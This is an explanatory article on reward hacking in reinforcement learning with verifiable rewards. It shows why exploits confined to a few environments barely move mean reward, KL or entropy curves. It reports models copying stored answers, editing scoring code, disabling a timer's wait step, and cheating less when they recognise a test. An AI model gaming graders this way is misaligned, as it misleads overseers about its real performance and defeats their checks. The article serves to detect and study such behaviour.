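# Reward hacks confined to a few tasks and hidden by aggregate training metrics

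## How reinforcement learning runs are trained, graded and logged

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models by using a program to check each answer and rewarding the answers that pass. Developers use it to improve models at mathematics and programming and, more recently, at office work and other jobs with many steps. Models sometimes learn to pass the check without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. A hack may work in only a handful of the hundreds of task types in a training run. Developers commonly follow a run through averages over all its tasks, so a model can come to use the hack in nearly every attempt at those few task types while the averages look like ordinary learning.

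The term RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for turning a pretrained language model into an assistant. Until then, reinforcement learning for language models had relied mostly on a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a function that returns 10 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. The verifier is the program or model that accepts or rejects a response and so sets its reward. For a school mathematics problem, it can simply compare the last number in the response with the known solution. For code, it usually runs tests. Most later work uses rewards of 1 and 0, so the average reward equals the pass rate, the share of attempts that the verifier accepts.

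### Environments

When the model can act, a task needs more than a question and an answer key. It needs an environment, which consists of the surrounding software, the tools and the grader. Barber and Denain describe some typical cases in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, for which they interviewed people at AI labs and at the startups that supply those labs. In one case, the model gets a code repository with a failing test suite and has to fix the bug. In another, it gets a copy of a spreadsheet program and has to build a pivot table, which the grader compares with a reference solution.

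Some developers use "environment" to mean a single container with one task, while others use it for a whole collection of tasks. Here it means a family of training tasks that share a setup, tools and a verifier. For example, each environment in *TRON* (2026), a training suite for visual reasoning, is a program that generates new puzzles at several levels of difficulty and checks the answers.

Runs now mix many environments. *Tulu 3* trained on about 30,000 prompts from three sources. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) used 21 environments at once, because training on one at a time caused severe regressions on other benchmarks. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a model across 147, and *TRON* has 520. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), on the next model in NVIDIA's series, reports that with so many environments, each domain contributes only a few samples to any one batch, which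 dilutes what the model learns about it. NVIDIA's concern was balance between skills, but having so few samples can also make it harder to see what is happening in a single domain.

Engineers can compute a metric over the whole batch or over a subset of its prompts. A subset with its own metric is called a stratum. Grouping prompts by environment is the obvious choice, since the logs usually include the environment's name, but engineers can also group them by difficulty level or data supplier.

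### One training step

A training step begins with a batch of prompts from across the environments. Some trainers draw them at random, and others favour prompts that the model solves some of the time. The model makes several complete attempts, called rollouts, at each prompt. A rollout on a mathematics problem is reasoning followed by an answer, while one in an agent environment may include dozens of tool calls. The verifier scores every rollout, and the trainer compares each score with those of the other rollouts on the same prompt. The trainer then changes the model's weights to make the better rollouts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

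The standard form of that comparison comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The older method, PPO, trained another network of about the model's own size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the average of the group. If rollout i has reward rᵢ, its group-relative advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

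and every token of the rollout (a token is a word or a piece of one) receives that same value. A positive advantage raises the probability of those tokens, and a negative one lowers it.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and one passes. The group mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the single success gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If six of the eight pass, each success gets only +0.58 and each failure gets −1.73. A rare success is therefore strongly reinforced, however the model achieved it. Some trainers omit the division by the standard deviation. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely used open-source implementation, describes an option to turn it off and cites evidence that the division biases training by question difficulty.

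When all eight rollouts in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward on that prompt. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that this holds however many of the rollouts were wrong. If the model succeeds on a prompt one time in five, all eight rollouts will fail in about 17% of groups. This is why Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2–3% of the time.

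To limit how far a step can move the model, the trainer clips the update once a token's probability has changed by more than a set proportion since the model produced the rollout. Many recipes also penalize drift from a reference model, normally the model from before reinforcement learning began. The advantage depends only on the verifier's score.

### Reward hacks

A reward hack is behaviour that earns reward from the grader without doing the task as intended. The problem is older than language models. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could keep circling and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, it scored on average 20% higher than human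 players.

A coding task might ask for a function that sorts a list of numbers. The verifier runs the function on three lists and compares the outputs with the correct ones. The model can open the test file, and it writes a function that recognises those lists, returns the stored outputs, and returns nothing useful for any other input. The verifier accepts the function. The exploit is the particular method a hack uses to get its reward, which here is copying the expected outputs from the test file.

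The verifier in that example has a flaw that makes it accept such a function no matter who writes it, and the model has a habit of writing one. These two problems have different remedies. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) defines the distinction precisely. Each prompt has a set of wrong responses that the verifier accepts, and with a fixed verifier this set never changes during training. The hacked share, which is the probability that an accepted response belongs to that set, does change. A flaw can therefore be present for a whole run and do no harm because the model never finds it, and the hacked share can rise from 1% to 90% without any change to the verifier.

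Nothing in the training step prevents that climb. Suppose three of eight rollouts sort the list properly, three use the stored outputs and two fail. All six accepted rollouts receive the same advantage of +0.58. If every rollout passes, half of them by cheating, the advantages are all zero and the reward does not favour honest work over the exploit. Moya and colleagues make the general point that the quantity RLVR maximises depends only on how often the verifier accepts, so it can rise while correctness falls.

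Real exploits are often about this crude. The reward hacks that Zarov and colleagues list from their work on Avalon-M1 include leaked reference answers, solutions that the model could recover from the environment, and lookup tables. In November 2025 the US standards agency NIST gathered cases from tests of finished models. Some models edited the scoring code, and some searched a repository's history for the future fix. Moya and colleagues cite a subtler case from earlier work, in which tasks asked for a general rule behind some labelled examples. Models often listed the label of each example instead, and the verifier checked only those labels.

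RLVR is safer than training on a reward model in some respects, since a test suite doesn't reward flattery or long answers. But Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that verifiers check a narrow outcome and ignore how the model reached it. Barber and Denain's interviewees, who build these graders for a living, consistently named robustness to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality.

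### The three curves

A training run produces too many rollouts for people to read, so engineers watch summary curves. An older *Training FAQ* from Hugging Face recommends starting with mean reward and KL divergence. The third curve engineers watch is usually entropy.

Mean reward is the sum of all rewards in the batch divided by the number of rollouts:

mean reward = (1 / BG) × Σ r

where B is the number of prompts and G the number of rollouts per prompt. People take a rising curve to mean that the model is getting better at the tasks. That reading can fail even without any cheating. In *LegoEnv* (2026), which trained a 27-billion-parameter model on automatically built environments, the pass rate in evaluation rose from 37.6% to a band of roughly 38–41% within 40 steps and stayed there, while the training reward went on rising. The model was still fitting its training tasks after it had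 stopped learning anything that carried over.

KL divergence measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. For a prompt x and responses y sampled from the trained model π,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

KL is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A value of 0.69 nats means that the trained model gives its own responses, in the geometric average, twice the probability the reference model does. A KL of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over a thousand-token response, so it matters whether a chart shows KL per token or per response. Trainers estimate KL from the rollouts they already have. *DeepSeekMath* uses ρ − log ρ − 1 for each token, where ρ is the reference model's probability for that token divided by the trained model's. This estimate is never negative.

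KL is usually read as a measure of how far training has moved the model. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a 2026 lecture, Lambert describes a run as healthy when the reward climbs while the KL rises and then fluctuates, and warns that a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model. Older Hugging Face guidance was to keep it between 0 and 10. *Tulu 3* gives some support to the concern about large values, since its models' average benchmark scores typically fell as KL grew. But KL can rise both when a model learns to factor polynomials and when it learns to open the answer file, so it doesn't show which of the two the model has learned.

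The KL curve is also less available than it used to be. Many recent recipes drop the KL penalty, and the current Hugging Face trainer leaves it off by default and logs KL only when the penalty is on. A team can still measure KL without penalising it, as the run in Lambert's example did, but it then has to keep a reference model to compare against.

Entropy measures how spread out the model's choices are. At each position in a response the model assigns a probability p(v) to every possible next token v, and the entropy there is

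H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one token and 0.69 nats when it splits it evenly between two. The logged figure is typically the average over all tokens in all rollouts. Engineers use it to gauge exploration. A gradual decline is expected as the model settles on methods that work. A sudden collapse is a bad sign because near-identical rollouts tend to get identical scores, which leaves the trainer with no score differences to learn from.

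All three curves come from the model's probabilities and the verifier's scores, and neither contains independent evidence about whether an accepted answer is right. Moya and colleagues prove that a monitor with only the training record, even a complete one, cannot distinguish a run with hacks from a run in which every accepted response is correct. The theorem assumes the monitor has no outside knowledge of what a correct answer looks like, whereas an engineer can open a rollout and recognise a hard-coded answer. The engineer can also use a strange-looking curve to decide where to look, but confirming a suspected hack takes an audit, which checks accepted responses against evidence the verifier did not use.

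### A worked example

A hypothetical run has 200 environments of equal size, a number between those of Avalon-M1 and *TRON*. Each step draws 512 prompts at random and makes 8 rollouts per prompt, for a total of 4,096 rollouts, each with a reward of 0 or 1. On average, each environment supplies between two and three prompts and about 20 rollouts per step.

Prompts vary widely in difficulty. Their pass rates have a standard deviation of 0.35, compared with 0.29 for an even spread between 0 and 1, so there are many prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves.

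In 4 of the 200 environments, the verifier has a flaw, such as a reference answer in a file that the model can read. The flaw allows a confined exploit, meaning one that works, or that the model uses, on only a small share of the training prompts. The pass rate in those four environments is 0.20 before the model discovers the exploit and 0.95 once it has learned to use it, and the entire increase comes from copied answers. The four environments contribute about 10 prompts and 82 rollouts to a typical step. The verifier accepts about 16 of those rollouts before the model discovers the exploit and about 78 once it has learned to use it. The other 4,014 rollouts in the batch come from environments without the flaw.

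## Why averages over the whole run barely move

Suppose the prompts in a run fall into several strata. If stratum k supplies a share wₖ of the prompts and has mean reward rₖ, the mean reward over the whole batch is

mean reward = Σ wₖ rₖ

When the mean reward in one stratum rises by d and nothing else changes, the overall mean rises by w × d, where w is that stratum's share of the prompts. In the hypothetical run, the four flawed environments supply 2% of the prompts and their pass rate goes from 0.20 to 0.95, so the overall mean rises by 0.02 × 0.75 = 0.015. For example, it might rise from 0.500 before the model finds the exploit to 0.515 once the model uses the exploit almost every time.

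The curve already moves by about that much from one step to the next, because every step draws new prompts. With 512 prompts whose pass rates have a standard deviation of 0.35, the standard error of one step's mean is 0.35 / √512, or about 0.0155. Random variation among the eight rollouts adds a little more. The exploit's whole effect is about one standard error. An exploit with the same gain per prompt would have to work on about 6% of the prompts, or a dozen environments instead of four, to raise a single step's mean three standard errors above its old level.

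Smaller batches are even noisier. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) trained one model on 100 game tasks, with 1,024 rollouts per update in groups of 32, so each update had only 32 groups. If pass rates there varied as they do in the hypothetical run, the standard error of a step would be about 0.06, four times the shift. If two of the 100 tasks had a flaw and the trainer drew tasks at random, about half of all updates would contain no rollouts from either.

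### KL and entropy

The KL of a run is also an average over prompts, so the same arithmetic applies. Suppose that in the flawed environments the probability of the exploit goes from 0.01 to 0.90. (Honest successes then fall from 19% of rollouts to 5%, which gives the pass rates of 0.20 and 0.95.) To find the least KL this can cost, sort every response into one of two classes, those that use the exploit and those that don't. Merging responses into classes can never increase KL, so in those environments

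KL ≥ 0.90 × log(0.90 / 0.01) + 0.10 × log(0.10 / 0.99) ≈ 3.8 nats per response

A KL divergence of 3.8 nats per response is a big change in behaviour, but if it occurs on only 2% of prompts, the average over all prompts is 0.02 × 3.8, or about 0.08 nats per response. On a chart of KL per token, with responses of a thousand tokens, that is 0.00008 nats.

An exploit that the reference model would almost never have used raises KL only a little more than a likelier one would, because KL depends on the logarithm of the starting probability. If the exploit had started at a probability of one in a million, the KL in the flawed environments would be at least 12 nats, but the average over the run would still rise by only about 0.24. An increase that small is easy to miss within the range of 0 to 10 that Hugging Face once recommended.

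Trainers usually average entropy over tokens, so an environment's weight is its share of the tokens, and an exploit that shortens responses reduces that weight. Suppose every environment starts at 0.40 nats per token with 1,000-token responses, and entropy in the flawed 2% of environments drops to 0.10 as the model settles on copying the answer. If response lengths stay the same, the mean falls by 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006. But copying an answer takes few words, and if the hacked responses shrink to 100 tokens, the flawed environments supply only 0.2% of all tokens and the mean falls by 0.0006.

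### What a small KL permits

Many developers penalise KL in the hope that a model which stays close to its reference can't exploit the reward very far. But Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high mean reward while its KL from the reference model is arbitrarily close to zero. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t.

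The proof takes a very large reward t and shifts probability so that responses with rewards above t occur with probability c/t, for some constant c. Those responses alone contribute at least c to the mean. The KL cost is at most about

(c / t) × log(1 / P(reward > t))

where P is the probability under the reference model. With a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero as t increases. The resulting model behaves normally almost all the time and very occasionally produces something with an enormous reward. If the error in the reward is what makes the tail heavy, the model need be no more useful than it was before training.

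Kwa and colleagues prove that such a policy exists, but they don't claim that training would usually find it. The result also doesn't apply to a verifier that gives a reward of 0 or 1. They prove that with light tails the possible gain in reward shrinks to zero along with the KL, and they note that bounding the reward prevents the catastrophe. The two open reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed. When they searched for token sequences that fooled one of these models, the best sequence was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have required 13 nats of KL, and it would have raised the mean reward by less than 0.03.

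When rewards lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that the mean reward can rise by at most √(KL / 2). An average KL of 0.08 nats allows a rise of up to 0.20. The confined exploit needs a rise of only 0.015, so bounding the reward does not protect against it.

Because it applies to the average, a KL cap of 0.1 nats leaves room for the full exploit, provided the policy stays very close to the reference model in the other environments. Applying the same cap to each prompt separately would limit the exploit to about 8% of rollouts where it works. The serious drawback is that it would limit honest learning on hard prompts just as much.

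Later work has mostly looked for a better measure of distance than KL. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) tested penalties based on chi-squared divergence alongside KL penalties. Chi-squared divergence takes the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's, squares it, averages that over the reference model's responses and subtracts 1. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, studied the Rényi divergences, a family in which a parameter α sets how heavily large probability ratios count. KL is the limit as α approaches 1, and α = 2 gives the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence. They proved that limiting Rényi divergence with α above 1 also limits the gain in reward for a broad class of tails, including some heavy ones. In their experiments, higher values of α reduced reward inflation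 compared with KL. Common reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so in one set of experiments they had to add the heavy tails artificially. In another, they attacked the reward model directly.

Arithmetic on the hypothetical run suggests why these measures might also help with confined exploits. The comparison is between the exploit and an honest improvement that raises the pass rate from 0.50 to 0.60 on all the other prompts, counting only these changes in frequency. The exploit adds 0.08 nats to the average KL and the improvement adds 0.02, a ratio of about 4 to 1. For chi-squared, the exploit adds 1.6 and the improvement adds 0.04, a ratio of 40 to 1. But a correct method that went from 1% to 90% of rollouts in four environments would also add 1.6 to chi-squared.

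### Noise and honest learning

Noise in the reward curve is the easier problem, because averaging over time reduces it. Over a window of 50 steps, the standard error of the mean reward falls from 0.0155 to 0.0022. The difference between two such windows, one before the exploit and one after, has a standard error of about 0.0031. The shift of 0.015 is nearly five times that, which is too large to attribute to chance.

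The harder problem is attributing a rise in the mean reward to the exploit, since honest learning raises it too. Suppose honest learning lifts the mean from 0.45 to 0.60 over 500 steps. That is 0.015 every 50 steps, the same as the exploit's whole contribution. If the exploit spreads during one 50-step stretch, the mean rises by 0.030 and then returns to its old pace. An engineer who notices the faster stretch can explain it innocently in several ways, because learning is rarely steady. When Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained 25 separate models, each on a single task, training returns improved across all six families of games, but the pace and stability differed from task to task. An average over many such curves will have fast and slow stretches even without cheating.

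Worse performance elsewhere can also cancel the rise. If the pass rate in 20 of the honest environments drops by 0.15, the mean falls by 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015, and the curve stays flat. The engineer sees a plateau, which is common in training, even though the model has become worse at 20 kinds of task and learned to cheat in four others.

Moya and colleagues express the attribution problem as an identity. Let p be the pass rate and q the hacked share of accepted rollouts. For small changes,

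change in correct answers = (1 − q) × change in p − p × change in q

Correctness falls whenever the last term outweighs the one before it. Simulations of a simple choice problem demonstrated this with starting hacked shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The reward rose in all three cases. Correctness improved at 0.1, improved and then declined at 0.3, and declined throughout at 0.5.

Another experiment used a small language model. The task was to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so copying the hint was a hack. Before reinforcement learning, the model was fine-tuned on a mixture of correct answers, hacks and failures. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only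 2.2% of the answers were correct. The reward curve alone still looked like a success, even though the hack worked on every prompt and so was not diluted by tasks where it failed.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) makes a similar argument about training on learned reward models, citing earlier work in which quality fell past a certain KL divergence while the reward kept rising.

### When the pooled share of hacks misleads

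An engineer could audit a random sample of accepted responses from the whole run and track the percentage that are hacks. This percentage is much better evidence than the reward, but it is the average number of hacks divided by the average number of acceptances, so it can change even if the hacked share stays the same on every prompt.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, worked this out for a very small model that answers 64 multiplication problems. The model is small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. As a baseline they used an idealised form of RLVR that multiplies the odds of acceptance on each prompt by the same factor s. If a is a prompt's initial pass rate, its new pass rate is

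s·a / (1 − a + s·a)

All accepted answers to a prompt, right or wrong, become more likely by the same factor, so the hacked share on that prompt doesn't change. In the setting studied, the average of the per-prompt shares stayed at about 0.13, but the pooled share rose by 0.057.

Two groups of prompts are enough to reproduce the effect. Suppose a run makes 1,000 rollouts on easy prompts and 1,000 on hard ones. The verifier accepts 80% of the easy rollouts, and 5% of the accepted ones are hacks. It accepts only 10% of the hard rollouts, but 40% of the accepted ones are hacks, because the model rarely solves a hard problem without hacking. Training then multiplies the odds of acceptance by nine in both groups.

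| Stratum | Accepted before | Hacks before | Hacked share before | Accepted after | Hacks after | Hacked share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 40 | 5% | 973 | 49 | 5% |
| Hard | 100 | 40 | 40% | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| Pooled | 900 | 80 | 8.9% | 1,473 | 249 | 16.9% |

The pooled share of hacks nearly doubles because hard prompts now supply a third of the accepted answers, up from a ninth. An accepted answer to a hard prompt is exactly as likely to be a hack as before, so training is not favouring hacks over honest answers. The verifier still needs repair, because the number of hacks has tripled.

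The error can also go the other way. If the two hacked shares are swapped, so that 40% of accepted easy answers and 5% of accepted hard answers are hacks, the pooled share falls from 36% to 28%. Hacking then appears to be declining, although the hacked share has not fallen on any prompt.

Li and colleagues give a formula for the total drift as s grows without limit:

total drift = −Cov(pass rate, hacked share) / mean pass rate

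Both quantities on the right are values before training, taken across prompts. The pooled share rises if hacks make up more of the accepted answers on prompts with low pass rates, and falls in the opposite case. In the table's example, the formula gives a total drift of 13.6 percentage points, from 8.9% to 22.5%. An engineer can avoid the problem by calculating the hacked share for each prompt and then averaging, as Li and colleagues do in the rest of their study.

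### Exploits that averages reveal

Dilution disappears as w approaches 1. If an exploit works on almost every prompt, the averages change about as much as the behaviour does, and some such exploits are easy to notice.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward hack that the researchers found by accident. They were training a model with another language model as the verifier, which compared each answer with a reference solution. The trained model stopped solving problems and began to answer with bare openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the verifier kept accepting. Mean response length fell below 30 tokens and KL divergence surged, unlike in a normal run. In a separate test, the same verifier accepted "Thought process:" as the answer to about two thirds of the questions in two general reasoning datasets. Because such an opener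 works on most questions whatever their subject, the hack doesn't stay inside one environment.

However, a hack that works on every task doesn't always stand out in the averages. The hint-copying hack of Moya and colleagues also worked everywhere, and Li and colleagues saw rewards of at least 0.973 even in runs where a wrong answer accepted on every prompt greatly reduced accuracy. The openers stood out because they changed the form of the responses as well as their correctness. A hack that produces answers of normal length and style would affect the averages much less, apart from a reward that looks too high for the difficulty of the tasks.

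Response length was also the early sign in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). In one experiment, GRPO trained a model on a single example where a bare final answer earned a high reward. Mean response length fell from 510.7 to 45.7 tokens within 58 steps, mostly in the first 20, and accuracy on several mathematics benchmarks declined afterwards. If the same collapse had affected only 2% of the prompts in a larger run, the mean would have fallen by about 9 tokens.

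## Why exploits take hold in some tasks and not in others

An exploit stays hidden in the averages only while the model uses it on a small share of the prompts. Tests of finished models show that hacking is often this unevenly spread across tasks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) gives some of the clearest figures. It comes from METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems carry out long technical jobs on their own.

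### Concentration in an earlier model

METR ran OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on two suites of tasks. On HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks, o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a small set of machine-learning engineering problems, it hacked in roughly 30% of runs, more than 43 times as often. On one RE-Bench task, METR found hacking in every run.

In one of METR's examples, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip, and the scorer compared the program's output with an answer it had already computed. o3's program traced back through the running code to that stored answer and returned it. It also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the chip to finish, so the program seemed to take almost no time. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. On another task, instructions not to cheat made almost no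 difference. Both results make unclear instructions a poor explanation for these hacks.

METR was testing o3, so the model received no reward for its scores. METR treats the behaviour as evidence of what o3 had learned in training on similar tasks. The figures show where the learned behaviour appears, but only indirectly where o3 learned it.

METR also searched the two suites in different ways. An unusually high score on RE-Bench can be a sign of hacking, so METR read the runs with such scores. When it found hacks in three families of tasks, it read every o3 run in those families. This turned up far more cases, because many attempts at hacking fail and leave the score low. HCAST scores stop at 1, and many tasks are pass or fail, so a high score there doesn't suggest a hack. METR instead had another language model flag suspicious HCAST runs, which people then reviewed.

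METR compared the two methods by applying both to RE-Bench runs by an older Claude model. Together they found five hacked runs. Both methods found two, the language model alone found another two, and the score check alone found one. If the methods miss runs independently of each other, these counts imply about six hacks in total (3 × 4 / 2). But five cases are too few for a firm estimate, and both methods could miss a failed, well-disguised hack. METR warned that its figures might be significant underestimates.

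Part of the 43-fold gap may therefore come from the closer reading of RE-Bench. But that could explain the whole gap only if the language model had missed about 42 of every 43 hacks in HCAST, and it caught four of the five known hacks in the comparison. The concentration is almost certainly real, even if the factor of 43 is unreliable. The count also depends on what qualifies as a hack. In one task, o3 often tried to read answers that it wrongly believed were available, and METR decided to count those attempts.

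METR suggested several reasons for the gap. In RE-Bench, the model can see the entire scoring function, which makes it easier to bypass and may also prime the model to think about bypassing it. RE-Bench tasks may also be harder. The scaffolding, meaning the software that gives the model its tools and runs it turn by turn, was different too. Because these factors all differ between the suites, METR's comparison can't separate their effects. That would take an experiment that changed one factor at a time, such as running the same tasks with the scoring code visible and then hidden.

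Some newer evidence suggests that priming can matter a great deal. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments on agents that could see a shared record of one another's submissions. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat also cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". But a worked example of a cheat is a much stronger cue than scoring code, so these results don't establish that METR's explanation is right.

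### Rates in current models

The best current models cheat far less in tests than o3 did on RE-Bench. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026. The tracker reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the launch, adds that the scenarios come from 11 environments and gives the rates for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

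| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. The averages, like a training curve, can also hide cheating that is concentrated in one scenario. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and almost never in the other 24 would score about 4%, and so would a model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario.

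A small test from November 2026 suggests that the first description fits at least one of these models better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 on an unfinished benchmark of honeypots, tasks that tempt a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable cheated in close to 0% of runs in almost every environment, but it cheated in a substantial number of runs in two of them, which raised its benchmark average to about 10%. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged about 30%.

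The result is tentative, as peralice stresses. In a honeypot where Fable 5.2 did cheat, adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). Fable 5.2 may therefore behave well in many honeypots because it recognises them as tests. On an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, it exploited the flaws. An environment where a test like this finds no hacks could still have an exploit that the model would use in training.

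Measured rates also depend on the kind of task and on how closely someone reads the runs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) checked 22 models on 23 offensive cybersecurity tasks, where models could search the web for a published solution or read the answer from the evaluation's own files. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% without cheating, so cheated passes made up about 15% of all runs. An earlier NIST audit of logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, had found cheating in only 0.3% of them, a rate about 50 times lower.

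### How an exploit grows within one task

None of these tests tracks an exploit during training. A short calculation shows why, under group-relative training, an exploit can become dominant in one task but fail to spread in another.

Let p be the probability that the model uses the exploit on a given prompt. The log-odds, z = log(p / (1 − p)), are easier to work with because they can take any value. Suppose, as a simplification, that training can change only z. A small increase in z raises the log-probability of a rollout that uses the exploit by 1 − p per unit of z, and lowers that of any other rollout by p per unit.

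The trainer weights each of these changes by the rollout's advantage. If A is the average advantage of rollouts that use the exploit and B the average for the rest, the push on z is

p × (1 − p) × A − (1 − p) × p × B

Advantages within a group sum to zero, so pA + (1 − p)B = 0. Substituting for B leaves

change in log-odds per step = η × p × A

where η is the step size. The exploit grows at a rate set by how often it occurs multiplied by how much better than average it scores.

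A rare exploit spreads slowly at first because, although it may have a large advantage, it seldom appears in the rollouts. With eight rollouts per prompt, an exploit used in 0.1% of rollouts appears in only 0.8% of groups. At 1% it appears in 7.7% of groups, and at 10% in 57%. Each success makes the next one more likely, so growth speeds up until the exploit is common enough to lose most of its advantage.

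In the hypothetical run, honest attempts in the flawed environments pass about 19% of the time at the start. If that stays fixed and the exploit always passes, groups of eight rollouts give these values:

| Rollouts using the exploit | Average advantage A | p × A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.72 | 0.0017 |
| 1% | 1.69 | 0.017 |
| 10% | 1.46 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.17 |

An exploit's log-odds rise about 220 times as fast when its probability is 50% as when it is 0.1%. Going from 0.1% to 1% takes about nine times as many steps as going from 1% to 10%. An engineer who inspects rollouts during the first stretch will probably see no exploits, and the later stretches may be over before the next inspection.

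The factor A depends on how often honest attempts pass. Suppose the model uses the exploit in 1% of rollouts. If honest attempts never pass, the exploit has an average advantage of 2.58. If they pass half the time, its advantage is 0.92, and if they pass 90% of the time, it is 0.23. The same exploit therefore grows about eleven times as fast on an impossible task as on an easy one. If the model learns the honest method quickly, A shrinks, and the exploit may lose its advantage before it becomes common.

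A is zero in any group whose rollouts all get the same score. The calculation treats the task in isolation, but in a real model, training on other tasks can also raise or lower p.

### An exploit planted in a small model

Few experiments have varied these factors on purpose. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (May 2026), Prime Intellect planted an artificial exploit in Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters. Each run lasted 100 steps with a batch size of 128. The company, which offers reinforcement learning as a hosted service, says such a run cost $0.64 and took half an hour.

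The model had to write short texts under explicit rules. One prompt asked for five sentences on the benefits of exercise, all in lowercase, without commas, with the word "energy" at least twice, and so on through nine rules. A program checked the rules and produced a visible reward. The trainer secretly mixed in a second reward for using an unrelated word, usually "silver":

reward = (1 − w) × visible reward + w × hidden reward

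Here w is the weight on the hidden reward. The hidden reward was 1 if the word appeared and 0 if it didn't, and no prompt told the model about it. Because the exploit is a single word, nobody has to judge whether a response is a hack.

The first experiment varied how often the model used the planted word before training, with a separate run for each word. The prompt was to write a story about an ancient forest, with no further rules.

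| Planted word | Frequency before training | Steps until half the responses contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Even "Tuesday", which has no obvious place in a story about an ancient forest, went from appearing in almost no responses to appearing in nearly half. Prime Intellect concludes that training can amplify any exploit, however rare, but takes longer to amplify rare ones.

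The times roughly match the calculation above. If the honest reward is flat and groups are large, A equals √((1 − p) / p). The growth rate is then about √p, and the time to takeoff is roughly proportional to 1/√p, using the starting value of p. "Copper" began about 25 times rarer than "forgotten", so it should have taken five or six times as long, but it took about four. "Tuesday" began 50 times rarer and should have taken about eight times as long, but it took more than nine.

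But the lowest starting frequencies in the table are less precise than they look. All six starting frequencies match counts out of 640 responses (1, 2, 3, 10, 50 and 535). If they were calculated from those counts, the figure for "Tuesday" comes from a single response, and the true frequency could be anywhere from a few thousandths of a percent to almost 0.9%. At 0.16%, the word would appear in a batch of 128 about once every five steps, so luck with the first few appearances would also affect the timing.

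Rarity may not be the only reason the model learned "Tuesday" slowly. During that run, nine other tracked words changed in frequency by more than five percentage points. "Iron" rose by 20 points and "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became rarer. The model had moved from atmospheric fairy tales to adventure stories with specific details, where a weekday fits better. Learning "copper" caused almost no such changes, since a forest story can easily include a copper key. An exploit that fits the model's usual approach may spread faster than an equally rare one that requires a different approach.

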